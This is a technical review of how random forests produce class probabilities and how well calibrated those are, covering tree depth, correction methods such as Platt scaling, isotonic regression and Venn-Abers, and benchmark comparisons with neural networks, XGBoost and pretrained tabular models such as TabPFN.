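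A forest like this can still classify cases as accurately as possible. Suppose every patient has a 60% risk of illness, and the forest is 98% confident that each one is ill. Calling them all ill would be right 60% of the time, and no method could do better. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (2018) includes a simulated forest that gives "catastrophically poor" probabilities but has the lowest possible error rate. The paper describes the foundations of vote counting as ad hoc, and calls it surprising that forests tend to give good probabilities in practice.

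According to Shaker and Hüllermeier, Boström found in 2008 that forests of voting trees had better Brier scores than forests that averaged leaf shares, although the averaging forests were more accurate and ranked cases better. Averaging seemed to bias the probabilities towards an even split, and votes offset some of that bias because they are more extreme.

### Extreme trees and cautious averages

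A single tree grown until every leaf is pure gives every input a probability of 0 or 1. In 2001, Zadrozny and Elkan described two faults in such trees. The algorithm searches for splits that make the leaves pure, so the leaves look purer than the population they represent. The leaves are also small, so a slightly different training set could reverse their probabilities.

Averaging reduces the second fault, but by less than the number of trees suggests, because all the trees learn from the same patients. In the simplest case, a forest with a single feature, each fully grown tree gives a new patient the label of the nearest patient in its bootstrap sample. The nearest patient in the whole training set is in 63% of the samples, so the label comes from that patient in 63% of the trees. It comes from the second nearest in 23% of the trees, where the nearest is missing, and from the third nearest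 in 9%, where both are missing. Even a forest of a thousand trees would therefore base almost all of its probability on three patients.

If the true risk is 20% for everyone, a fifth of new patients will have an ill patient as their nearest neighbour, and the forest will give each of them a risk of at least 63%. Adding trees can't fix this. With more features, different trees split on different ones and compare the new patient with different earlier patients, which spreads the weight over more of them.

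Averaging has the opposite effect when the outcome is nearly certain. If a patient is sure to be healthy, the forest gives a risk of 0 only if every tree does. If one tree in 100 gives a risk of 1 instead, the forest gives 0.01, and if noise in the samples causes 8% of the trees to make that error, it gives 0.08. No tree can go below 0 to compensate. The same problem occurs near 1, so averaging makes it hard for a forest to give probabilities close to 0 or 1 even where they would be right.

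This explanation comes from Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana's *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning* (2005). Their results for forests were more mixed than the usual summary suggests. They trained ten kinds of classifier on 4,000 cases from each of eight two-class problems. Before any correction, forests were among the best three by squared error and log loss. But the forests' reliability diagrams were good on only three of the eight problems, even though the diagrams showed the best-calibrated version of each method. On the other five, the forests' probabilities were too close to 0.5, most clearly on two letter-recognition problems.

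Bagged trees, which use bootstrap samples but consider every feature at each split, were better calibrated than random forests. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana attribute the difference to the random choice of features, which makes a forest's trees vary more and so disagree more often. An example in older scikit-learn documentation shows the same pattern. The forest's probabilities cluster around 0.2 and 0.9 and rarely come near 0 or 1.

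### How deep the trees should be

Splitting to purity can be worse than not splitting at all. In the earlier example from Shaker and Hüllermeier, with eight inputs whose true probabilities run from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected Brier score is 0.50 for a tree with no splits, 0.38 for a tree with one split, and 0.75 for a tree that splits until every leaf is pure. The last tree predicts only 0 or 1, so it scores 2 for each wrong label and 0 for each right one, and an expected score of 0.75 means that 37.5% of its labels are wrong. The tree with one split gets 25% wrong.

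The grouping loss measures how poorly the tree separates inputs with different true probabilities. In this example, it rises from 0.025 to 0.12 with more splits, even though splitting should help to separate such inputs. Pure leaves allow only two predictions, so the tree still has just two groups, and stray training cases put some inputs in the wrong group. The calibration loss rises much more, from 0.005 to 0.29.

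The best depth is a compromise between these losses. If half the cases of some kind are positive, the share in a leaf of four such cases is typically off by 0.25, while the share in a leaf of 100 is off by 0.05. But a leaf of 100 may have to combine cases with quite different risks.

To test this, Shaker and Hüllermeier generated data from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class. They knew the formula for each cloud, so they could calculate the true probability at every point and measure each forest's average squared error. With 1,000 points and two features, a maximum depth of 4 gave a smaller error than 2 or 8. At a depth of 2 the trees were too simple to match the true probabilities, and at 8 the predictions scattered widely around them. Increasing the number of trees from 5 to 50 and then to 500 reduced the scatter.

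They then varied how much the two clouds overlapped, using 2, 5, 10 and 20 features. With few features and heavy overlap, the default forest's probabilities were too extreme, as they were in the one-feature example. A forest with 500 trees had the same problem. Limiting the depth of the trees fixed it, as did every method they tried for correcting the probabilities afterwards. When the clouds overlap completely, every true probability is 0.5 and the best tree has no splits.

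With more features, the trees were more diverse and the default forest's probabilities became less extreme, but the error at moderate class overlap got worse. The ECE followed a different pattern from the true error and tended to be lowest at moderate overlap, so a study of real data that relied on the ECE alone might have misjudged which problems are hard for forests.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) gives another example in which a regularised forest, one restricted to limit overfitting, is better calibrated than an unregularised one.

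### Spikes around training cases

In *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) trained a forest of deep trees to distinguish five types of ovarian tumour, using data from 5,900 women. They scored it by how often it could pick out the woman with a given type from a group of five women, one with each type, so guessing would score 0.20. The forest scored 0.97 on its training data, which looks like severe overfitting, but it scored 0.56 on new patients, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.52.

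Maps of the forest's predictions explained the contrast. The predicted probability of each tumour type rose in sharp spikes around the women in the training data who had it. Where many of these women were close together on the map, the spikes merged into a broad area of higher risk, which also held for new patients. A woman who was isolated on the map produced a narrow spike that reflected only chance. Few new patients fell inside such a spike, so it did little harm to the ranking.

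Barreñada and colleagues simulated 192 scenarios to see how this affects calibration, with 1,000 training sets in each. The scenarios differed in the kind and number of features, the difficulty of the task, the size of the training set (200 or 4,000) and the minimum leaf size (2 or 20). They measured calibration by its slope, which is the multiplier on the predicted log odds that best fits the outcomes. Predictions are overconfident if the slope is below 1 and underconfident if it is above 1.

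On new data, the median calibration slope ranged from 0.45 to 2.34 across scenarios, so forests were overconfident in some and underconfident in others. Larger leaves and larger training sets both raised the slope, so more data doesn't reliably improve calibration. Forests that were underconfident with 200 training cases were even more so with 4,000. Barreñada and colleagues suspect that this happens because a forest gets its probabilities by averaging leaf shares and doesn't fit them to the outcomes as logistic regression does.

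On their training data, the forests were underconfident in every scenario, with median slopes from 1.10 to 19.4. This happens because each tree is trained on a bootstrap sample, which leaves out about 37% of the patients. Suppose the outcome affects 20% of patients. For a training patient who has it, the 63% of trees trained on that patient give a probability near 1, and the other 37% might give 0.2, so the forest gives about 0.70. For a training patient without it, the same calculation gives 0.07. The forest separates the two groups perfectly, but 0.70 is too low for a patient who has the outcome. The training slope was almost unrelated to the slope on new data (a correlation of −0.11), so checking a forest's calibration on its training data doesn't show how well calibrated it will be on new patients.

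Textbooks often recommend fully grown trees, which usually do little harm when only the predicted label matters. Barreñada and colleagues advise against them for estimating probabilities. Other researchers have suggested a minimum leaf size of 5% or 10% of the training set. When Barreñada and colleagues chose the size by log loss on three medical datasets, the best values were 8 patients for ovarian tumours (0.1% of the training set), 261 for deaths after brain injury (2.1%, by their figures) and 591 for types of stroke (3.9%). No single rule would have suited all three, so it is better to tune the size on each dataset.

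### Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-Abers

Another option is to leave the forest as it is and correct its probabilities afterwards, using labelled cases that it didn't train on. Temperature scaling does this for networks. Researchers more often use other methods for forests, and most of these methods were designed for two classes.

Platt scaling passes the forest's probability *s* through an S-shaped curve:

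$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

It chooses *a* and *b* to minimise the log loss on the calibration cases. It needs little data because it fits only two numbers. But no choice of *a* and *b* leaves every probability unchanged, so the method distorts the probabilities of a forest that was already calibrated. For example, with *a* = 4 and *b* = −2, probabilities near 0.5 barely change, but 1 becomes 0.88 and 0 becomes 0.12.

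Applying the curve to the log odds of *s* instead avoids this problem, because setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 then leaves the probabilities unchanged. With *b* fixed at 0, this version is the same as temperature scaling. A forest's probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log odds, so they need a small adjustment first. Beta calibration, a similar method with three parameters, can also leave calibrated probabilities unchanged.

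Isotonic regression assumes only that the true probability never falls as the forest's probability rises. It fits the calibration outcomes with the non-decreasing step function that has the smallest squared error. Suppose five calibration cases have forest probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and their outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average. The corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

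The example also shows the method's weakness. A new case with a forest probability of 0.7 would get a corrected probability of 1, based on two calibration cases. If its outcome were 0, the log loss would be infinite. In the 2005 tests, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression with fewer than about 200 to 1,000 calibration cases, while isotonic regression did at least as well with 1,000 or more.

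Venn-Abers prediction runs isotonic regression twice for each new case, first as if its outcome were 0 and then as if it were 1. For the new case at 0.7, the first run gives 0.5 and the second gives 1. The width of this interval shows how little evidence there is at that point. To get one probability, Shaker and Hüllermeier start from the midpoint *m* and move it towards 0.5 in proportion to the width:

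$$p = m + (p_1 - p_0)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - m\right)$$

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the results of the two runs. The new case gets 0.75 + 0.5 × (−0.25) = 0.625, a much more cautious estimate than 1. Under certain assumptions, the method guarantees that the interval contains the true probability on average.

### Ten versions of a forest on 30 datasets

Shaker and Hüllermeier tested these four methods and three others on 30 real two-class datasets. Of the three others, curtailment stops a tree from using leaves that hold too few cases. Parameterized probability adjustment (PPA) raises the probability of the top class by a fitted amount. Rank calibration adds up the trees' rankings of the cases and applies isotonic regression to the result. They compared all seven methods with the default forest, a forest with 500 trees, and a tuned forest, for which they tried 50 random combinations of depth, leaf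 size and other settings.

The table gives each version's average rank over the datasets, where 1 is the best possible and 10 the worst.

| Version | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default forest, 100 trees | 3.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Tuned forest, 100 trees | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Large forest, 500 trees | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Platt scaling | 6.0 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
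| Beta calibration | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.4 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Venn-Abers | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Curtailment | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| PPA | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Rank calibration | 8.6 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 5.7 |

The tuned forest had a better average rank than all seven methods on accuracy and the Brier score. Only Platt scaling ranked better on log loss, and only slightly. Only Venn-Abers ranked better on the ECE, with an average rank of 2.7 against the tuned forest's 4.9. Even that gap was not statistically significant, and the significance tests placed the tuned forest in the top group on all four measures.

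Isotonic regression had the worst log loss, averaging more than three times the tuned forest's. This is expected, because it can produce probabilities of 0 and 1 from little data. Venn-Abers builds on the same step function but avoids those extremes, and its average log loss was close to the tuned forest's.

Venn-Abers' good result on the ECE is weaker evidence than it looks. Half of the datasets had fewer than 800 cases, and each test used a tenth of a dataset, so often only a few dozen cases were spread over 20 bins. Chance then accounts for much of the measured error. The ECE also favours methods that concentrate their predictions on fewer values, because each bin in use then holds more cases. In an experiment on synthetic data, Venn-Abers' predictions were much more concentrated than the tuned forest's. Venn-Abers ranked third from last on the Brier score, which needs no bins.

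The comparison was somewhat unfair to the correction methods, since most of them had to give up a tenth of the data for calibration. The synthetic experiments suggest that this wasn't the main reason for their poor results. In those experiments, Shaker and Hüllermeier kept the training set fixed and added calibration cases, up to as many as the forest had trained on. The corrections improved, but none brought the probabilities as close to the true ones as tuning did. PPA, which fits only one number, needed the fewest calibration cases, while isotonic regression and rank calibration needed the most.

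The accuracies suggest that the corrected forests in the real-data test were also tuned. On a dataset of brain-wave recordings, for example, the default forest was right 93% of the time, the tuned forest 72%, and the forest with Platt scaling 73%. If the corrected forests were tuned, the table is mostly evidence that correction adds little to a tuned forest, and weaker evidence about correcting a default one.

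The brain-wave result is also a warning about tuning, which nearly tripled the Brier score there. This one dataset is the reason that the tuned forest's mean Brier score over all the datasets is worse than the default forest's, even though its average rank is better. The search changed several settings at once, so the benefits on real data can't be credited to depth alone. (The 30 datasets are probably only 29, because two sets of breast cancer data have the same size and identical results for every version.)

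Using 500 trees instead of 100 is the simplest improvement, and it gave the best ranks on accuracy, the Brier score and log loss. The gain was largest for log loss, which makes sense because a forest gives a class a probability of exactly 0 only when every tree gives it 0, and this is less likely with 500 trees. Extra trees don't help when classes overlap heavily and there are few features, as the synthetic data showed, so such problems still need shallower trees.

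### The Laplace correction and out-of-bag data

The Laplace correction also deals with unanimous forests, by adding one imaginary case of each class to the counts. This prevents an infinite log loss, but if each leaf holds a single case, the forest can never give a probability above 0.67. That is far too low if the trees agree because the case is easy.

The results on the 30 datasets fit this. The correction generally improved the log loss and the ECE but made accuracy and the Brier score worse, though not every change was significant for every version of the forest. With curtailment, all four effects were significant. Boström had already reported in 2007 that the correction made accuracy and the Brier score worse. Whether it is worth using therefore depends on how harmful a confident mistake is.

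Out-of-bag predictions make it possible to calibrate a forest without setting any cases aside. About 37% of the trees are trained without a given case, so the average of their predictions is an out-of-sample forecast for it. The whole training set can therefore be used both to train the forest and to calibrate it.

Shaker and Hüllermeier compared calibrating on out-of-bag data with calibrating on a separate set, measuring accuracy, the Brier score, log loss and ECE. For isotonic regression and beta calibration, out-of-bag data gave significantly better results on all four measures. Venn-Abers and PPA improved on three measures and got significantly worse on none. Platt scaling improved on every measure except ECE, which got worse. Rank calibration improved in accuracy but got worse on the other three.

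Each out-of-bag prediction comes from about 37 trees in a forest of 100, so it is noisier than the full forest's prediction. Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, found that the out-of-bag error rate can be too high, especially with few cases, many features and classes of equal size. A correction fitted to out-of-bag predictions could make the forest's probabilities underconfident, although Janitza and Hornung didn't test this.

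### Later tests of the corrections

Two larger studies from 2026 include forests among many other classifiers. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested five corrections on 21 kinds of classifier, using two-class tabular data. On average, Venn-Abers and beta calibration each reduced log loss by 14% and Platt scaling reduced it by 10%, while isotonic regression increased it slightly. Platt scaling helped in only half of the cases. When a classifier already gave good probabilities, correction often had no effect or made them worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug note that their design can't separate the effect of a correction from the effect of training on less data.

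*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of corrections in nearly 2,000 experiments, 169 of them with random forests. Methods that fit a smooth curve did better than those that sort predictions into bins. Both studies pool their main results over all the classifiers, so they are better evidence about the corrections than about forests.

Correction can still improve a forest's probabilities a great deal. In *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), a forest's ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.045 with Platt scaling and to 0.034 with isotonic regression, and both methods cut its Brier score by more than half. The corrected Brier scores were below 0.03, so the outcomes must have been almost certain. The uncorrected forest was therefore probably underconfident, with probabilities too far from 0 and 1. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana described this fault in 2005, and applying an increasing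 function to the probabilities can easily fix it.

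## Networks and forests compared on the same data

Deep networks and random forests can both be overconfident or underconfident, so their reputations don't reliably predict which will do better on a given problem. A fair comparison uses the same training cases and the same test cases for both. Studies that do this have reached opposite conclusions, largely because the kinds of data and the preparation of the classifiers differed from study to study.

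### Similar accuracy-rejection curves in 2020

When Shaker and Hüllermeier introduced their uncertainty measures for forests in 2020, they also compared a forest with a small neural network. The forest had 50 trees, each at most ten levels deep, with the Laplace correction in every leaf. The network had two layers of 32 units before the softmax and used DropConnect, a variant of dropout that switches off random connections between units instead of whole units. DropConnect stayed on after training, so 50 passes through the network gave 50 different predictions, the same number as the forest had trees.

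The forest and the network were each trained on a random 70% of the data and tested on the rest, with test cases set aside in order of uncertainty, starting with the most uncertain. The paper shows average curves over 100 such splits for two medical datasets, spect and diabetes. Accuracy rose for both classifiers as more cases were set aside, and the paper reports no big differences between the two. It mentions very similar results on other datasets but doesn't show them.

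This is only indirect evidence about predictive entropy. The curves rank cases by expected entropy and by mutual information, the two parts of predictive entropy, but never by their total. The datasets are also small, with 267 and 768 cases. A test set from spect has about 80 cases, so when half are set aside, one case changes the accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. Averaging over 100 splits smooths the curves, but every split reuses the same 267 patients. The network was also tiny, with fewer than 2,000 weights, so its results may not apply to the large networks that have a reputation for overconfidence.

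### Thirty small tables

In 2025, Shaker and Hüllermeier ran a much larger comparison on the 30 two-class datasets they had used to test corrections for forests. Each dataset has between 130 and 14,980 cases. For most kinds of classifier, they tried 50 random combinations of settings. The networks had two to four layers of 25 to 100 units. They left an ensemble of ten networks and a forest of 500 trees untuned because tuning them would have taken too long.

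The comparison also included XGBoost, a popular version of boosted trees. Boosting grows small trees one after another, fitting each one to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their outputs instead of averaging them.

The table gives average ranks over the datasets, from 1 (best) to 11 (worst), along with two plain averages.

| Classifier | Brier score rank | Log loss rank | ECE rank | Mean ECE | Mean accuracy |
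|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned forest, 100 trees | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.077 | 87.4% |
| Untuned forest, 500 trees | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.081 | 88.4% |
| Tuned XGBoost | 3.3 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 0.089 | 87.9% |
| Tuned logistic regression | 4.7 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 0.093 | 87.0% |
| Tuned network | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 0.077 | 84.0% |
| Untuned ensemble of ten networks | 6.7 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 0.086 | 84.8% |

The ranks are slightly off because the published results for two of the 11 classifiers are identical, which must be a copying error.

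The forests clearly did better than the networks on the Brier score and log loss. The tuned forest had a lower Brier score than the tuned network on 24 of the 30 datasets. The 500-tree forest again did at least as well as the tuned one and took less than 1% as long.

The tuned forest still has the better average rank by ECE, but its mean ECE is the same as the tuned network's. Shaker and Hüllermeier remark that the network belongs to the best-calibrated group by this measure, although networks are known for overconfidence.

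### A low ECE from predicting the base rate

The network's good ECE is largely misleading. A classifier can get a low ECE by always predicting the base rate, like the football program that gave every home team a 60% chance. An accuracy equal to the majority class's share of the data is a sign of this. The tuned network's accuracy was within 0.4 percentage points of that share on 11 of the 30 datasets. The table compares the tuned forest and network on these 11 datasets and on the rest.

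| Datasets | Forest's mean ECE | Network's mean ECE | Forest's mean Brier score | Network's mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 where the network's accuracy matched the majority share | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.094 | 0.129 |
| 19 others | 0.079 | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.102 |

(These Brier scores count only one of the two classes, so they are half the size of scores by the earlier definition.)

On the 11 suspicious datasets, the network had a lower average ECE than the forest but a much worse Brier score. On the other 19, the forest was better on average by both measures. The network had a lower ECE than the forest on ten individual datasets, eight of which are among the 11.

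The Brier score can show whether the network was just predicting the base rate. A classifier that always does so gets a score equal to the majority share times the minority share. For eeg, a set of brain-wave recordings, that is 0.551 × 0.449 = 0.247, and the network also scored 0.247. For SPF, a set of faults in steel plates, it is 0.227, and the network scored 0.228. On both datasets, then, the network had learned almost nothing that distinguished one case from another, yet its ECE was only 0.040 on each. The tuned forest's ECE was even lower, at 0.035 on eeg and 0 on SPF, so these two datasets don't explain why the network's average ECE looks as good as the forest's.

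The software-defect dataset kc3 is a better example. The network's ECE was 0.015 and the forest's was 0.100. Predicting the base rate for every case would give a Brier score of 0.085, while the network scored 0.079 and the forest 0.073. So the network learned something about individual cases, but only about half as much as the forest by this measure. Its accuracy still matched the majority class's share of the data because defects are rare, and even good probabilities for a rare outcome may seldom exceed 50%.

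The small test sets favoured nearly constant predictions, just as they favoured Venn-Abers. Shaker and Hüllermeier also kept the class shares almost the same in every test set, so each kc3 test set of about 46 modules contained four or five defective ones. A constant prediction of 9.4% would therefore have an ECE of about 0.01, while a forest's more varied predictions would have a much higher ECE by chance alone.

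### Unscaled features as a likely cause

On SPF, the tuned forest classified every case correctly, logistic regression 99.9% of them, and the tuned network only 65%. A network can represent anything that logistic regression can, so the network's training must have gone wrong.

The likely reason is that nobody put the features on a common scale. The paper doesn't mention scaling, which networks usually need. If one feature has values in the millions and another lies between 0 and 1, the large one dominates the network's weighted sums and makes training unstable. A tree is unaffected because it compares one feature at a time with a threshold, and measuring that feature in different units just changes the threshold.

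The other results on SPF fit this explanation. The support vector machine, which is also sensitive to scale, also reached only 65%. Logistic regression is somewhat sensitive to scale too, but the search over its settings included fitting methods that work well with unequal scales. The ten-network ensemble had a log loss of 1.70 bits, compared with 0.93 for always predicting the base rate.

Feature scaling can't explain all the poor results on eeg, however. A tuned decision tree was right only 55% of the time, the same as the network, even though trees don't depend on feature scale. Tuning also made the forest much less accurate on eeg, so tuning seems to have failed for several methods.

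These results are good evidence that forests give useful probabilities on small tables with little preparation. They are much weaker evidence about how a carefully prepared network would compare, because poor scaling may also have worsened the networks' results on datasets where they did learn something.

### Forests on images, text and sound

Forests did far worse in a 2026 comparison on a different kind of data. People with few labelled images often start with a large pretrained network, called an encoder, that turns each image into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers. They leave the encoder unchanged and train a small classifier on the embeddings. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, compared nine such classifiers on embeddings of images, text and sound. They ran 22,820 tests on 14 datasets, with 2 to 10 classes and 5 to 1,000 training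 examples per class.

One of the nine was TabPFN, a network trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables. During training, it received the labels for some of a table's rows and predicted the labels of the others, and its weights were adjusted to lower the log loss. For a new problem, the user supplies labelled examples along with the unlabelled cases, and TabPFN returns class probabilities for the unlabelled cases without changing its weights.

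This design avoids the usual cause of overconfidence because every artificial table is new to TabPFN, so memorising earlier labels doesn't help. The log loss then rewards true probabilities, at least on average over the artificial tables. How accurate the probabilities are on real data depends on how closely the data resemble those tables.

TabPFN had the best average rank on the ECE among the nine methods, at 2.9. The two-layer network came sixth with 5.3, and the random forest came last with 7.3. The forest was also last on log loss, and it was seventh on accuracy.

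Zhang and colleagues then applied temperature scaling to all nine classifiers, fitting the temperature by cross-validation on the training examples. The table shows five of the classifiers on tasks with ten classes, 100 training examples per class and embeddings reduced to 96 features.

| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after scaling | Log loss (bits) | Log loss after scaling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
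| TabPFN | 91.3% | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Two-layer network | 90.0% | 0.054 | 0.020 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Logistic regression | 89.7% | 0.065 | 0.020 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Random forest | 87.5% | 0.256 | 0.021 | 1.02 | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.6% | 0.034 | 0.037 | 2.21 | 2.19 |

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, removed almost all of the forest's calibration error and brought it level with the small network's. The forest still had a higher log loss than the network because temperature scaling can't improve how well it separates the classes. TabPFN gained little, which fits Manokhin and Grønhaug's finding that correction often doesn't help when the probabilities are already good.

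Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the forest was overconfident or underconfident, but their figures imply that it was mostly underconfident. Confidence can't exceed 1, so in any group of predictions, average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong labels. The forest got 12.5% of its labels wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.125 of its ECE of 0.256, and underconfidence must account for at least 0.131. If the entire ECE came from underconfidence, the forest's average confidence was about 62%.

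The number of features probably matters here. On ten-class tasks, the forest's ECE rose from 0.13 with 8 or 16 features to 0.28 with 64 or 96, while the two-layer network's fell from 0.13 to 0.07. Embeddings spread their information over many features, so a forest's random choice of features gives different trees different parts of it. That would increase the disagreement between trees, which Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) gave as the reason forests are underconfident.

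The paper does not describe any tuning of the forest, so tuning might have reduced the problem before any temperature scaling. The forest's lower accuracy suggests that it was also a poor choice for this kind of data.

The nearest-neighbour method's ranking depends heavily on the measure. The method uses a vote among the five most similar training examples, weighted by their similarity. It came second on ECE but next to last on log loss, because it gives a probability of zero to any class missing from those five examples.

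### Pretrained networks on ordinary tables

TabPFN has many competitors that work in the same way. *TABRELIBENCH* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 pretrained networks, including four versions of TabPFN, on 160 classification datasets. Each dataset contributed at most 10,000 cases, half for training and half for testing. The conventional methods in the comparison were RealMLP (a modern network for tables that trains on each dataset from scratch), XGBoost, and Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), which add up many small trees and average over many plausible versions of the sum.

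The table gives medians over the datasets, and the average rank on the ECE among all 16 models.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | ECE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 3.5 | 90.2% | 0.153 | 0.018 | 5.3 |
| TabDPT 1.1, the pretrained network with the worst ECE rank | 89.3% | 0.162 | 0.027 | 10.9 |
| Tuned XGBoost | 88.3% | 0.181 | 0.029 | 10.4 |
| BART | 88.0% | 0.189 | 0.045 | 11.3 |
| Tuned RealMLP | 88.6% | 0.180 | 0.031 | 12.6 |

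All 11 pretrained networks had better average ranks than every conventional method on accuracy and the Brier score, and all but TabDPT 1.1 also did on the ECE. Pretraining seems to matter more here than the choice between networks and trees. RealMLP and XGBoost are close to each other, and both are well behind TabPFN.

The comparison was a little unfair to RealMLP and XGBoost. They were fitted to only four-fifths of their training data, because the rest was used to choose settings or decide when to stop, while the pretrained networks used all of theirs. The differences in ECE are also close to what chance could produce. A perfectly calibrated classifier that is right 90% of the time could have an ECE of up to about 0.013 with 5,000 test cases and 0.029 with 1,000, so a good part of even TabPFN's 0.018 may be sampling noise. The pretrained networks also had better Brier scores, which sampling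 noise doesn't bias.

Each pretrained network can average several predictions made from differently prepared versions of the same table. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of predictions from 1 to 32, the median Brier score improved for all 11 networks, but the class-by-class ECE improved for only five. This difference is understandable, since averaging tends to make predictions both more accurate and less confident.

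The benchmark has no random forest, and XGBoost is a poor substitute because it fits its probabilities to the labels by minimising the log loss, which a forest never does. The tuned forest and tuned XGBoost had similar Brier score ranks on Shaker and Hüllermeier's 30 datasets, so a forest might come close to XGBoost on this benchmark too, but this is a guess.

### A clinical simulation with known risks

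A patient's true risk is never known in real data, so even a large benchmark can measure calibration only indirectly. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, avoided this problem by simulating patients with known risks. Before the main run, he registered the analysis plan, including the rules for judging one method better than another.

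The study compared three pretrained networks with a form of logistic regression called FLIC. FLIC uses a penalty that keeps the model stable when few patients have the outcome, then adjusts the model so that its average predicted risk equals the observed rate. The 48 main scenarios combined four relationships between features and risk, three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%) and four training set sizes (200 to 3,000 patients). The table shows the number of scenarios in which each network's calibration error, measured against the true risks, was similar to, lower than or higher than FLIC's.

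| Pretrained network | Similar | Lower | Higher | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 44 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mitra-v2 | 44 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| TabICLv2 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The networks did better than FLIC only with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, when about six patients in the training set had the outcome. However, the plan defined "similar" so broadly that even the true risks counted as only similar to FLIC in 12 of the 48 scenarios. In 1,000 further scenarios with randomly chosen features and settings, the networks had a clearly lower error than FLIC in 25% to 38% and a clearly higher one in none. Overall, the networks were probably no better than a good logistic regression in most cases, but better in some.

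The regression was more overconfident than the networks. With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, FLIC's median calibration slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, well below the ideal value of 1. TabICLv2's was between 0.83 and 0.85. TabPFN-3.5's median slopes with 200 or 500 patients were between 1.02 and 1.19, so its predictions tended to be underconfident.

No method was reliably calibrated, even with 3,000 patients. Ebrahim counted how often a trained model had roughly the right average risk, calibration slope and intercept. At an event rate of 10%, FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 passed this test in 63% to 78% of simulated samples, and TabICLv2 passed in 8% to 13%. At an event rate of 3%, the first three passed in 35% to 50% of samples, and TabICLv2 passed in 1% to 3%.

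TabICLv2's poor result is partly due to a setting its developers chose. They divide the model's raw scores by a temperature of 0.9, which makes every prediction more extreme. For example, a risk of 3% becomes 2.1%, so the model tends to understate the risk of rare events. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 3%, its average predicted risk was about 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points too low. In separate tests with 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10%, changing the temperature to 1 removed up to about half of the model's calibration error.

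Ebrahim also tried the methods on four real clinical datasets. None of them stayed calibrated when the event rate changed between populations, as often happens when a second hospital adopts a model. Suppose the death rate is 10% where the model was trained and 5% where doctors use it, but the patients who die have the same mix of features in both places, as do those who survive. Each patient's odds of death are then about 0.47 times what the model predicts, so a predicted risk of 20% should be 10.6%. A better classifier wouldn't solve the problem, because it can't detect the change in death rate from a single patient's features.

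Recalibrating on 500 local patients largely repaired the damage. But it can increase error if the model is already good or the local sample is small. For models trained on 3,000 simulated patients, recalibrating FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 or Mitra-v2 on 500 more raised the average error by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. In one scenario with 500 training patients, recalibrating TabPFN-3.5 on only 100 more raised its error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

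### What changes the ranking

Some tabular datasets suit networks better than forests. In Hill-Valley, one of Shaker and Hüllermeier's 30 datasets, the 100 features are heights along a line, and the task is to tell a bump from a dip. The tuned forest was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the ten networks were right 76% of the time and logistic regression 96%. No single height gives the answer, so a tree has to compare heights indirectly, through many splits on one feature at a time, while a weighted sum can compare them all at once. Forests do best when a few features are informative on their own, which is more typical of patient records than of embeddings.

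The difficulty of the dataset can matter more than the choice of model. Zhao and colleagues found that calibration was worse on datasets where a case's nearest neighbours often belonged to other classes. Across the 160 datasets, this class overlap had a rank correlation of −0.78 with accuracy and 0.64 with ECE. Larger training sets were associated with a lower ECE, but only weakly with a better Brier score. Part of the association with ECE is probably an artefact, because datasets with more training cases in this benchmark also had more test cases, which reduces sampling noise.

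Training can leave an accurate network badly underconfident. Zhang and colleagues adapted a sound encoder to recognise spoken digits from 50 examples of each. The network was right 98% of the time, but its confidence never exceeded 0.25, and its ECE was 0.80. The raw scores started small and grew slowly, and training stopped when accuracy levelled off, before the scores were large enough to produce high confidence. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016. Guo and colleagues had found the opposite problem, overconfidence, in 2017.

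The better model can also depend on the score used. On one of the 30 small datasets, with 569 breast tumours, tuned XGBoost was more accurate than the tuned forest (96.8% against 96.1%). It was also better on both proper scores, with a Brier score of 0.024 against 0.031 and a log loss of 0.13 against 0.21 bits. Its ECE was worse, at 0.102 against 0.082, but with only about 57 tumours in each test set, the ECE was mostly noise.

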